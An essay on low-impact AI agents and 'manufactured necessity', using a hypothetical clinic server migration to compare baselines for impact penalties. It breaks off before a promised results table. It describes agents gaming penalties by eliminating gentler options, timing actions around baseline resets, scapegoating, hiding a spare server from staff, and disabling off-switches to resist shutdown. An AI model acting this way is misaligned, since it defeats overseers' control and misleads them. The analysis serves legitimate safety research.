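# Manufactured necessity through an AI agent's earlier actions

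## How earlier actions can make a harmful step necessary

A low-impact agent is a proposed kind of AI system that completes a task while changing the rest of the world as little as it can. Every task requires some change, so the designers have to allow the agent some impact, and a natural limit is the amount the task requires. But that amount depends on which ways of doing the task are still available, and the agent's own actions can eliminate some of them. An agent that has eliminated the careful way of doing a task can then truthfully report that only the destructive way remains. Manufactured necessity is an increase in the impact a task requires, caused by the agent's own earlier actions, whether or not the agent intended it.

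### Why the agent needs an allowance

The idea of low impact grew out of worries about AI systems too powerful for their designers to supervise in detail. *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, starts from the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron while affecting everything else as little as possible. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list everything the agent must leave alone. Such a list would be long and full of value judgements, and it would go out of date as soon as the agent could affect something new.

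In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) use the formula U = u − μR, where u is the agent's score on the task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ is the penalty's weight.

The penalty is meant to discourage side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change resulting from a plan that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) focuses on unnecessary disruptions and separates two cases that the broader definition groups together. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase with only a small delay, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. If the goal mentions only the omelette, the broken eggs are a side effect under the broader definition, but no sensible designer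 wants to forbid them.

So the agent must be allowed some impact, but it is hard to say how much. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and reducing it until the AI does something useful. They don't think this is safe. There may be no range of μ in which the AI is useful without being dangerous. Even if there is one, the designers might make a million small reductions while the AI still does nothing, and the next reduction could skip that range and make the AI dangerous.

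Tying the allowed impact to the task avoids having to guess a numerical limit. In Yudkowsky's wording, the agent should "affect as few things as possible, above the minimum necessary to achieve its task". He doesn't present this as a solution, and he goes on to show how it fails with a poor measure of impact. If every causal influence counts, then every act influences everything in its future, so all acts tie for the maximum and the instruction no longer constrains anything.

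Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary software agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for coding agents that do what the user wanted but also cause harm, such as deleting unrelated files. It warns that users may miss the damage because the task appears to have succeeded. Neither result gives a rate for manufactured necessity, since unauthorized changes of every kind are counted. However, errors in the office tasks were more frequent where the tasks involved dependent state and coupling between tools, which is suggestive because an early action can spoil a later one under those conditions.

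### Necessary impact in a worked example

Suppose an agent is assigned to move a clinic's records to a new server. The gentle way is to copy them through a spare server in two stages, each with an impact of 1. The harsh way is to take all the clinic's systems offline for a day and move everything at once, with an impact of 10. The agent can also release the spare server. Doing so has an impact of 1 and leaves only the harsh way. This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

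Write s for the state of the world at some moment, and s0 for the state when the task begins. The necessary impact, m(s), is the least total impact with which the agent can still complete the task from s:

m(s) = the minimum of I(a₁) + … + I(aₙ), over all sequences of actions a₁, …, aₙ that complete the task from s

where I(a) is the impact of action a.

| State | Ways still open | m(s) |
|---|---|---|
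| Start (s0) | Two copies (1 + 1), or the outage (10) | 2 |
| After the first copy | Second copy (1), or the outage (10) | 1 |
| After releasing the spare server instead | The outage (10) | 10 |

Excess impact is whatever the agent causes beyond the necessary impact, m. An agent that makes the two copies causes none. The definition doesn't specify the state at which to measure m. The outage has an excess impact of 8 if m is measured at the start, but none if m is measured after the release.

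The jump from 2 to 10 assumes that the agent can't get the spare server back. If it could do so at an impact of 1, m after the release would be 3, and the release would be a small waste.

A step is "necessary" here if the task can't be completed without it, even if the agent could avoid the step by abandoning the task. After the release, the agent can still stop, leave the records on the old server and tell the clinic what happened. People who say "I had to do it" easily confuse necessary in this sense with unavoidable, and an agent explaining its own conduct could do the same. The value of m(s) measures the harm required to finish the task, but it doesn't determine whether finishing is worth a day without patient records.

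Research on automated planning, which searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal, uses concepts closely related to m(s0). Klassen and colleagues call a plan change-minimizing if no other plan with the same goal ends nearer to the initial state. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, count the facts that differ between the beginning and the end of a plan. In their example, a truck has to deliver two packages and can do so with either of two equally long plans. One leaves the truck away from its depot and changes 6 facts, while the other ends with the truck back at the depot and changes 4.

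They also give a lower bound that is easy to compute and needs no planning, which is the number of facts the goal requires that are not yet true. For the truck this gives 2, which is too low because it leaves out the fact that a delivered package is no longer where it started. To find the actual minimum, m(s), an agent generally has to search through the ways of doing the task. If it searches badly, it will overestimate m(s) and allow itself more changes than the task needs.

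Both of these planning measures compare only the start and end of a plan, so a mess that the plan makes and then cleans up doesn't count. The clinic example instead adds up the impact of each step, because a day without records can hurt patients even if every system is back the next morning.

### Mistake, indifference and design

The agent could release the spare server by mistake. Its inventory may list the machine as unused, or the agent may wrongly believe that a direct copy will work while the clinic's systems are running. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) deals with side effects that arise this way. One remedy it describes leaves the agent as it is, unaware of its side effects, and has a human make simple changes to its surroundings so that fewer of them occur. At the clinic, an administrator could lock the spare server until the migration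 is over.

An indifferent agent, by contrast, may know perfectly well that the release closes the gentle way. It may still choose the release, which has the same impact as one copy and might save some rent. Klassen and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues (2016), who say that an objective about one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The usual example is a vase unrelated to the task, but here the agent neglects a way of doing its own task, which makes the indifference a bit odd. An agent that had to answer for its total impact would have a strong reason to keep the gentle way available. So this indifference suggests either that the agent looks only one step ahead or that it will not be penalized for the later outage, because by then the outage counts as required.

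That second possibility would also make it attractive to remove the gentler option deliberately. Suppose the outage would finish the job by tonight, while the two copies would take until the weekend. An agent that is trying to finish quickly, and may cause the outage only when nothing gentler is available, could release the spare server to rule out the copies. Whether this helps the agent depends on how the rule penalizes impact.

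These cases call for different fixes from the people who build and run the agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, makes a similar distinction. It lists an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files as an example of misaligned goals, and it recommends asking clarifying questions where the user's intent matters. If the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out, the document treats this as an execution error and recommends controlling side effects and staying within bounds.

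In terms of m(s), however, all three cases are the same, because in each one an action by the agent raised the necessary impact from 2 to 10. A rule written in terms of m(s) can therefore work without determining the agent's intentions, which is a real advantage with systems whose intentions are hard to establish. But the rule treats mistakes and deliberate schemes alike. It also still needs some account of causes, because if the spare server had simply broken down, m would have risen to 10 without anyone manufacturing the necessity.

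### What a check on the whole plan catches

If somebody reviews the agent's complete plan before it starts, the problem is easy to catch. The plan "release the spare server, then take everything offline" has a total impact of 11, and a plan with a total of 2 is available. The reviewer only has to compare the totals, without working out that the release causes the difference. A planner that minimizes total impact would never propose the release, since it adds 1 to the total and makes the lowest-impact plan unavailable.

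This works because the plan is complete and the agent follows it. Klassen and colleagues can rely on this because they work in classical planning, which assumes no other actors, no outside events, and actions whose effects the planner knows in advance. Agents in live computer systems have none of these guarantees, and the release can slip through in several ways.

Current safeguards check actions one at a time. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two of them. Progent grants each tool call the least privilege it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse. A privilege rule would probably let the agent release the spare server, because an agent in charge of a migration plausibly has the right to manage its own servers. A rule against irreversible actions would catch the release if the server is permanently gone, but it would also catch actions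 that tasks legitimately need, like sending an email. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that rewards for reversibility treat breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire the same. A guard of this kind would flag the release because it is permanent, without counting the 8 points of extra impact it adds to the rest of the job.

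Plans can also change after they are approved. Suppose the reviewer approves the two copies, and then the first copy fails, or the clinic asks the agent to cut its hosting costs. The agent drops the plan, releases the spare server and draws up a new plan, which consists of the outage. If the reviewer assesses the new plan from the present state, it passes with an excess of zero. The agent released the server between the two plans, each of which looked fine when the reviewer saw it. Work on plan stability, which Pozanco and colleagues mention, tries to keep a new plan close to the old one, but that doesn't help once the old plan has become impossible.

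Finally, the agent may have done the damage before the check took place. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) observe that an agent may already have taken an impactful action, either because it was not reasoning about impact at the time or because another incentive outweighed the low-impact requirement. The clinic's agent might have released the spare server last week as routine tidying, before anyone mentioned a migration. The migration then begins with a necessary impact of 10, and even a perfect review of the migration plan will find nothing wrong.

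### Three answers, and a different comparison

There are three main ways to write the rule so that it deals with a rise in m(s):

- The initial-state comparison judges the agent's total impact against m(s0), the necessary impact when the task began, so a later rise buys the agent no extra room.
- The stepwise comparison judges each step against m(s), recomputed from the current state, so the agent may always take the least harmful way that still exists.
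- The option-loss charge makes each action pay for its own impact plus any rise it causes in the necessary impact that remains, so the agent pays for closing the gentle way at the moment it closes it.

Most published work on side effects instead compares what the agent does with what would have happened if it had done nothing, which researchers call an inaction baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. Krakovna and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that their baseline represents what happens by default, and that it is not meant to be "an effective strategy for achieving a goal". At the clinic, doing nothing leaves the records on the old server. Against that baseline, the two copies are a small departure and the outage is a large one, but the baseline doesn't show whether the outage was avoidable. Finding that out requires a comparison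 with other ways of moving the records. An inaction baseline is useful for separating the agent's effects from events that would have happened anyway. But it also counts the intended result as a departure, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that this may push an agent to avoid its objective, or to restore the default outcome after achieving it. The two comparisons can be combined by measuring how far each way of doing the task departs from inaction and choosing the smallest departure, but this method keeps the baseline's faults. Arbital gives the example of an AI that must cure cancer with the least departure from inaction, and that therefore keeps the world's annual death statistics constant after the cure.

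The inaction literature contains an example similar to the released server. In a 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to leave a house to go to the store. It opens the door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the baseline restarts from the agent's latest position, it includes the broken vase as soon as the door is open, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. If the baseline runs from the beginning, the vase is still intact in the comparison, so the agent does have a reason. The timing problem is the same as at the clinic, but opening the door changes what happens if the agent does nothing more, whereas releasing the server changes how much harm it takes to finish the job. Applying a result about the first case to the second therefore requires a separate argument.

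## The case for fixing the comparison at the initial state

Under the initial-state comparison, somebody works out the necessary impact once, when the task begins, and holds the agent to that figure until the task ends. The excess is then:

excess = I(a₁) + … + I(aₙ) − m(s0)

For the clinic's migration, m(s0) is 2. The last row below assumes that the agent can get the spare server back with an impact of 1.

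| What the agent does | Total impact | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the two copies | 2 | 0 |
| Causes the outage at once | 10 | 8 |
| Releases the spare server, then causes the outage | 11 | 9 |
| Releases the spare server, gets it back, makes the two copies | 4 | 2 |

Releasing the server gains the agent nothing, because the outage still counts for 10 against a standard of 2, and the release adds 1. An agent that wanted the outage would do better to cause it without releasing the server first.

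### A standard the agent cannot move

The main attraction of the rule is that m(s0) depends only on how things stood at the clinic when the task began, so nothing the agent does later can change it. Suppose the agent gets approval for the two copies, releases the server anyway, and comes back with a plan for the outage. The reviewer adds the 1 already used to the 10 now proposed and compares 11 with 2. This does require a record of what the agent has done since the start, because the present state of the clinic doesn't show who released the server.

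Designers can penalize the excess by subtracting a multiple of it from the agent's reward. They can also use m(s0) to set a fixed cap on total impact.

When the agent is penalized in proportion to its impact, subtracting m(s0) alone doesn't change how it ranks its plans. The subtraction takes the same 2 off every plan, including doing nothing, so the ranking is the same as under a penalty on total impact. The allowance starts to matter when designers treat a negative excess as zero. Doing nothing and making the two copies then both carry no penalty, and the agent prefers the copies because they earn the reward for the task. This holds however large the penalty weight is, so designers could leave it high and avoid the risk of lowering it, which worried Armstrong and Levinstein.

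That only works if the estimate of m(s0) is about right. If it is too low, a high penalty stops the agent from acting at all, as before. If whoever makes the estimate overlooks the spare server, m(s0) comes out at 10 and the outage goes unpenalized. An agent that makes its own estimate therefore gains as much by overlooking the less harmful method as by actually removing it. Somebody else should make or check the estimate, which is at least feasible when each task needs only one estimate, made at a known time.

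A cap is a blunter rule. A cap of 2 or 3 rules out the outage both before and after the release, so an agent that released the server by accident has no permitted way to finish.

### Precedents that count from the start

The published rules most similar to this one compare the agent's behavior with doing nothing from the start. They use the same fixed starting point, but they don't account for what the task requires.

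Armstrong and Levinstein want there to be a real chance that the AI is never turned on, so that it can assign probabilities to what would happen in that case. They suggest sending the start signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future given that the signal arrived with the future given that it didn't. The signal has arrived or failed before the AI can act, so none of the AI's later actions can change what it is compared with.

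An AI that was never switched on is slightly different from one that is switched on and does nothing, because, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out, an agent's presence can itself influence its environment. A clinic that believes an agent is handling its migration won't hire a contractor to do it. Armstrong and Levinstein would reduce this difference by sealing the AI in a box, so that people can't see whether it is active. This is hardly practical for an agent that works with the clinic's staff all day.

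Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 for running a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode (the initial mode) instead of restarting it at every step (the stepwise mode). They pointed to the open door example, where only the initial mode gives the agent a reason to close the door. Several of the same researchers had recommended a stepwise baseline in their earlier paper on relative reachability.

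The door example is the paper's evidence for the change. The paper also reports experiments in gridworlds (small simulated grids), but these compare the initial mode with other kinds of reward, not with the stepwise mode. In one, an agent had to collect two coins without pushing boxes into positions from which it couldn't recover them. A reward for reversibility left two side effects per episode, and the exact version of the paper's method left none. So the initial mode can work, but the experiments don't show that it works better than the stepwise mode. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline instead of the recommended initial one, partly because the stepwise baseline avoids penalizing the effects of one action several times.

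An inaction baseline also has to be forecast again whenever someone applies it at a new moment. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) does this in a simulated environment by advancing a copy of the initial state by as many steps as the agent has taken. Because the simulation can be chaotic, the paper samples a distribution of outcomes. A clinic can't be copied and run forward this way. An initial-state baseline stays fixed, so it doesn't need a new forecast, although measuring the impact of each action may still require one.

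### Putting the vase back

The best-known objection to an initial inaction baseline is that it can reward an agent for undoing its own work. Krakovna and colleagues built a test for this in their 2018 paper. A vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back. This is the undesirable kind of offsetting, in which the agent reverses the effect its designers wanted.

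On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is a broken vase, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. An agent with an initial inaction baseline and a discounted reachability penalty, which counts a state as partly lost if it takes longer to reach, scored 0. This result depended on the measure as well as the baseline. Undiscounted versions that penalized only losses of reachability avoided the problem. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so these versions did not penalize it, and the agent had nothing to offset.

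The agent benefits from putting the vase back only if the intended result is penalized and putting it back lowers the total penalty. Neither condition holds for the rule used at the clinic. The two copies fall within the allowance, so the finished migration incurs no penalty. The rule penalizes each action once, so moving the records back would add to the total. Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proves the corresponding result for his own penalty, which measures how much each action changes the agent's ability to achieve various goals. His proof relies only on the fact that a sum of non-negative penalties can't decrease, so it applies to any rule that adds up impact in this way.

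The same feature removes the reward for cleaning up. If the agent deletes the clinic's appointment list and then restores it, the restoration counts as further impact. An agent under this rule will still make repairs that let it finish the task with less total impact, such as getting the spare server back, which lowers the total from 11 to 4. But it has no reason to make any other repair unless the task requires it.

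Designers who want repairs could measure impact as the distance between the starting state and the final state, but this brings back some offsetting. Suppose the finished migration accounts for a distance of 2, which is the agent's full allowance, and the agent has also needlessly wiped an archive, which adds 3. The excess is then 3. If the agent can restore the archive, that removes the excess, and the agent has no reason to touch the records. If the archive can't be restored, moving the records back cuts the distance from 5 to 3 and the excess from 3 to 1, and an agent that has already collected its reward would have a reason to do so. The vase problem therefore remains only when the agent has exceeded its allowance, can't repair the excess directly, and loses nothing by undoing the task.

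The remedy that Krakovna and colleagues suggest addresses the last of these conditions. Designers reward the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than for the act of taking it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues concede that nobody can expect a task reward to list everything the agent should leave alone. But they think it reasonable to expect the reward to specify which effects belong to the task, because that is part of saying what the agent should do. At the clinic, the agent would earn its reward for as long as the records were on the new server.

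Lindner and colleagues find three faults with rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to pursue the finished state while ignoring its side effects. Some tasks have no finished state, because they give rewards bit by bit. And an agent rewarded this way has a reason to avoid being shut down. The third fault seems the most serious for a low-impact agent, whose designers presumably want to be able to switch it off. Giving the reward once, after a check on a fixed date, would weaken that incentive, but the agent could then undo its work the day after.

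They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and suggest using a causal graph, which maps what leads to what. The agent would have to leave alone the effects of reaching the goal but could undo its other effects. They suggest this only for tasks with a definite goal state.

Naiff and Goel add that an initial inaction baseline pushes an agent to reverse its past actions as far as it can, regardless of the harm this does. They worry less about reversing recent changes, which is sometimes useful, than about reversing old ones, which people may have relied on when making decisions. Six months after the migration, the clinic's staff will have entered thousands of new results on the new server, and moving everything back could lose them. The agent has no such incentive if the clinic adds up the impact of each step. A clinic that measures distance from the start should make sure that the measure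 accounts for what people have built since then.

### Holding on to the old options

When Turner wrote, relative reachability compared the states the agent could still reach with those it could have reached had it never acted. He objected to counting from the start in this way because that imagined history moves further from the actual one over time. He argued that the agent would end up preserving opportunities that belonged to "some old trajectory", and he expected it to be "incredibly clingy". A clingy agent limits its own effects and also tries to stop other people and processes from changing things.

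One of the 2018 tests was designed to detect this. A belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and a clingy agent takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability produced this behaviour when they compared the world with a frozen copy of its starting state. It did not when they used an inaction baseline, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. This is only weak evidence against Turner, who expected relative reachability to pass the test but worried about what happens over longer periods.

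The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues goes further and proves that, when each action has only one possible outcome, an agent with no task reward can do no better than follow the default policy. Such an agent therefore gains nothing by meddling for its own sake, however long it runs. But a working agent does have a task, and as soon as it acts, its world differs from the imagined one in which it followed the default policy.

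The initial-state comparison is less exposed to this problem because m(s0) is a fixed number. The agent has no reason to preserve everything it could once have done, but it does have a reason to preserve the gentle way until the task is finished, and that can bring it into conflict with people. Suppose the radiology department asks for the spare server before the agent has made the first copy. If the agent hands it over, the only remaining way to finish the task causes an outage and gives the agent an excess of 8. It would do better to refuse, or to keep quiet about having a spare. Krakovna and colleagues reserve the word "interference" for departures from the default that serve some purpose other than the task, so their proof doesn't rule out this behavior.

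The clinic could agree to raise the standard to 10 whenever its own staff take the server away. The agent would then have no reason to resist radiology's request for the server, but it would have a reason to encourage one. Turner calls the general problem scapegoating, where an agent reduces its penalty by getting others to take responsibility for the impact. Neither version of the rule seems fully satisfactory when other people can make the gentle way unavailable. Having a human administrator decide about the server on its merits would help more than adjusting the formula.

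### Choosing the moment that counts as the start

All of this assumes that everyone knows when the task began. That is true for an agent that does one job and is then switched off. But an agent that works at the clinic for years has several possible starting points, and whether the release counts at all can depend on which one is chosen.

Deployment is the hardest moment for the agent to manipulate, and it is close to the one Armstrong and Levinstein chose, but it is a poor comparison point for an agent in long service. Suppose the clinic deploys the agent in January, orders it to give up the spare server in March and requests the migration in June. The migration would have needed an impact of 2 from the January state, so the reviewer would count the other 8 against the agent, even though it was following an order. The reviewer would also have to work out the necessary impact of every task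 since January, although the clinic has changed in the meantime.

Starting the comparison when the agent receives each task avoids this, and most people would probably choose it first. But it misses anything the agent did the week before. Starting at the last approval is worse if the reviewer disregards earlier actions each time, because the agent decides when to ask. It can release the server and then request approval for the outage.

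To stop offsetting where designers can't change the task reward, Krakovna has proposed restarting an inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the comparison restarts from a world in which the vase is safe, so putting it back counts as a new departure from the baseline. The method assumes that rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the agent also received small rewards for progress, each would restart the comparison.

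The same reset reopens the gap when it is applied to necessary impact. Suppose the agent's previous task is to cut costs by giving up one server. It could give up an old test machine or the spare, and either choice has an impact of 1. It gives up the spare as its last act in the task, collects its reward, and is then assigned the migration.

| Start of the comparison | Necessary impact | Impact caused | Excess |
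|---|---|---|---|
| A new start for each task | 1, then 10 | 1, then 10 | 0 |
| One start before both tasks | 3 | 11 | 8 |

If the comparison starts over with each task, the agent's record is clean, because the cost-cutting required a release and the outage was the only option left by the time of the migration. If the comparison is fixed at the initial state, the reviewer can see that giving up the test machine and making the two copies would have done both jobs for 3.

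Krakovna's version includes a safeguard for delayed effects. At each reset, it forecasts what will happen if the agent does nothing more. This would detect a vase that is about to fall, but it wouldn't detect the missing server, because that causes harm only if the agent carries out the migration.

It also matters whether the agent releases the server just before or just after the reward. If the comparison starts at the last reward and the agent releases the server after that, the server was still there at the start, so the necessary impact of the migration is 2 and the release followed by the outage has an excess of 9. If the comparison starts when the agent receives the migration task, a release in the idle time between the two tasks is counted for neither. The last reward is the safer of the two starting points, though an agent that expects the migration can get around it by releasing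 the server just before the reward.

If the reset followed a fixed schedule, the agent could not choose when it happened. Turner divides the agent's life into epochs, each much longer than the period over which the designers want it to plan. Within an epoch, the agent's past penalties stay on its record as long as it keeps acting. He added this because an agent without this record might keep pressing a button that incurs a penalty indefinitely if it kept being unlucky, since each new plan would look acceptable by itself. The penalties reset at the end of the epoch.

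Turner's penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so his reset clears the accumulated penalty without changing the method of comparison. Under the initial-state rule, a new epoch would also recompute m. An agent that could put off the migration until the next epoch could release the server on the last day of this one, for a penalty of 1, and begin again with a necessary impact of 10. Turner lists a similar trick, in which an agent delays its impact until the epoch is over. He also notes that his penalty covers less of the long term as the epoch's end approaches, and asks to what extent agents would wait for that moment. He considers committing to shut down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes acting, but the clinic's agent could avoid this by doing other work while it waits.

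Naiff and Goel describe the same difficulty for inaction baselines that run over a limited window. The agent may offset its actions inside the window, and the comparison leaves out whatever happens after it closes. Lengthening the window reduces the second problem but worsens the first. Under the initial-state rule, a longer period also means more changes by other people and more old orders that the agent might wrongly be held responsible for.

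The standard stays fixed only until the initial state is reset, so an agent that can cause a reset, or wait for one, can still change what counts as necessary. The clinic can make this harder by having a person decide when a new period begins. That person would need to check which servers, backups and permissions have disappeared since the last period began, and whether any work already scheduled would have needed them.

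## The case for recomputing the comparison at every step

The stepwise comparison recomputes the necessary impact before every action and charges a step only for impact above it:

charge = max(0, i − m(s))

Here i is the impact of the step, and s is the state just before it. A gentle step can't earn credit, because the charge never falls below zero. For the clinic's migration, the sums are:

| Plan | Step | i | m(s) before the step | Charge |
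|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle way | First copy | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| | Second copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harsh way at once | Outage | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Release, then harsh way | Release of the spare server | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| | Outage | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The copies incur no penalty and the immediate outage incurs a penalty of 8, as under the initial-state comparison. Only the last two rows differ. The release has an impact of 1, below the 2 that the migration requires at that moment, so it is not penalized. It also raises m(s) to 10, so the outage is not penalized either. This plan has the largest total impact of the three, 11, but its total penalty is zero.

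The rule compares a single step with the allowance for the whole remaining job. A stricter version that compared each step with the next step of the gentlest plan would still not penalize the release, because that next step is a copy with an impact of 1, and the release also has an impact of 1. The release does harm by removing an option, which neither version measures.

### Deciding from where things stand

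The case for recomputing the comparison at every step, despite that result, is that an agent can choose only among options that still exist.

Suppose the agent makes the first copy, and then a burst pipe destroys the spare server. The necessary impact jumps from 1 to 10, and nobody manufactured the rise. The lease on the old server ends on Friday, and losing the records would be far worse than a day offline. The original figure of 2 was for a migration that is no longer possible. If the clinic had set a cap of 2, the agent would have to stop, although the clinic would surely want it to continue. The stepwise rule lets the agent cause the outage. It would still penalize a clumsier method with an impact of 30 by 20, so the agent has to use the lowest-impact method left.

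A penalty on excess impact would also favour the outage over the clumsier method, even with the comparison fixed at the start. The two rules differ on whether the agent should finish at all. Under the initial-state comparison, finishing brings the total impact to 11 and the excess to 9, so a high enough penalty would lead the agent to abandon the clinic because of a burst pipe.

People also change the agent's situation. When the radiology department asked for the spare server, an agent using the initial-state comparison had a reason to refuse. The stepwise rule removes that reason, because m(s) rises once the server is given away, and the outage is then not counted against the agent.

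The rule also needs no log of what the agent has done, because a reviewer who arrives halfway through the job can work out m(s) from the present state of the clinic. But somebody has to search the remaining ways of doing the task before every step, and each search is another chance to overlook a gentle one.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* includes an example in which recomputing the comparison clearly helps. A person can shut an agent down, but has to spend one turn taking out the off-switch before pressing it, which gives the agent time to disable the switch. At first the agent predicts that a shutdown is unlikely and stays where it is. Once it sees the person take out the switch, doing nothing leads to a shutdown, so the agent now compares its options with a world in which it is off. Disabling the switch would be a large departure from that world, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If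 the comparison had stayed with the agent's first prediction, resisting the shutdown could have counted as keeping things as they were.

But the comparison would change in the same way if the agent had caused the surprise itself. A burst pipe and a deliberate release both raise m(s) to 10, so the rule treats them alike. I think this is the main point of disagreement over the rule. Looking only forward makes sense for an agent that must choose now, but the same agent also made earlier choices, when it could foresee what the rule would later allow.

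### Why Turner and colleagues restarted the baseline

The best-known stepwise method compares each action with doing nothing, not with other ways of doing the task. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it as the stepwise inaction baseline. At each moment, the agent compares acting with staying idle for that one step. Their penalty, before scaling, is:

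penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Each Q is the reward the agent could go on to collect by pursuing one of n auxiliary goals, which the designers supply only for measuring impact. The method, called attainable utility preservation, gives an action a small penalty if it leaves the agent about as able to achieve those goals as doing nothing for one step would.

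Two simpler baselines create bad incentives. Comparing the world with its starting state penalizes ordinary change, such as the moving hands of a clock, and so encourages the agent to interfere. Comparing it with what would have happened if the agent had never acted encourages the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Restarting the comparison at each step avoids both problems. Doing nothing never adds a penalty, and each action is penalized only once, so undoing a finished task doesn't reduce the total.

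Turner and colleagues also state what each baseline assumes about the people around the agent. The stepwise baseline assumes that they keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. That seems to describe a working clinic better than the assumption that somebody arranged everything properly on the first day.

Necessary impact also protects against undoing the task, though for a different reason. Once the migration is complete, m(s) is 0, so the agent would be penalized for the full impact of moving the records back. It would also be penalized for the full impact of any tidying up at that stage, even if it were welcome.

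### Forecasting delayed effects

Comparing the result of one action with the result of one idle step misses harm that arrives later. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact just after the action. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

*Conservative Agency* illustrates this with an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step brings a penalty of just 1, because an agent that wanted to stay on could idle for one step and still disable the switch at the next, so idling once barely sets back that goal. Comparing with the actual shutdown would instead give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight each step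 carries relative to the one before. With the paper's default γ of 0.996, the penalty would be 250.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens if the agent stays idle from some point on. The agent forecasts one future in which it acts and then does nothing, and another in which it does nothing throughout. In the off-switch example, the agent is still running at the end of the first forecast and shut down at the end of the second, so the penalty is large.

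Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment, so that harm arriving after the chosen cut-off still counts. For each forecast they compute:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

where Vₖ is the value of the state after k idle steps, for instance how easily the agent could reach some other state from there. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollout values.

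Rollouts have a drawback, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that jumps. The forecast assumes the agent does nothing after it jumps, not even prepare its landing, so the jump looks worse than it is. The clinic's first copy could have the same problem. If the agent stopped there for good, the staff would have records spread over two machines, and a rollout would count that against the first copy even though the second copy prevents it. In Turner's 2018 tests, an agent adapts to this in a gridworld where a dog paces across the route. The agent waits until near the end of its plan to cross, because by then the forecast no longer has it standing idle in the dog's way.

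Lindner and colleagues propose forecasting what happens if the agent follows its own policy, rather than if it does nothing. The necessary impact, m(s), is already closer to this approach because it assumes that the agent continues the task.

Comparing an action with other ways of finishing the task also works better when idleness is dangerous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash at almost any moment, so, as Krakovna and colleagues concede, an agent judged against doing nothing would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *SafeLife 1.0* warns that such an agent may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive option. Lindner and colleagues consider the stepwise baseline especially vulnerable to this problem, because it compares the agent with an idle driver at every moment of the trip. A baseline fixed at the start has the problem only if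 the car is already moving when the agent takes over. A crash is plainly excessive when compared with other ways of finishing the drive.

### The gridworld tests

Both teams ran experiments in gridworlds, and the stepwise baseline performed well. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with several measures of deviation and tested them in three small environments. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The researchers tried eight penalty weights for each combination and kept the best, so the scores reflect a well-tuned penalty rather than a designer's first attempt.

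In the sushi belt and vase belt environments, an agent using the stepwise baseline neither interfered with the sushi nor put the vase back under any version of the measure tested. The baseline of inaction from the start failed on the vase belt with five of the eight versions and gave mixed results with a sixth.

In the third environment, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route traps the box permanently in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. The choice among the three baselines made no difference here. The measure based only on whether the agent could return to the exact baseline state failed, because either push makes that impossible. The two measures of how much the agent had lost succeeded.

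Turner and colleagues used five environments. In each one the agent could earn a reward of 1 for its task, and the evaluators subtracted 2 for a side effect, which the agent couldn't observe. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions. Here are the results for attainable utility preservation under the different baselines:

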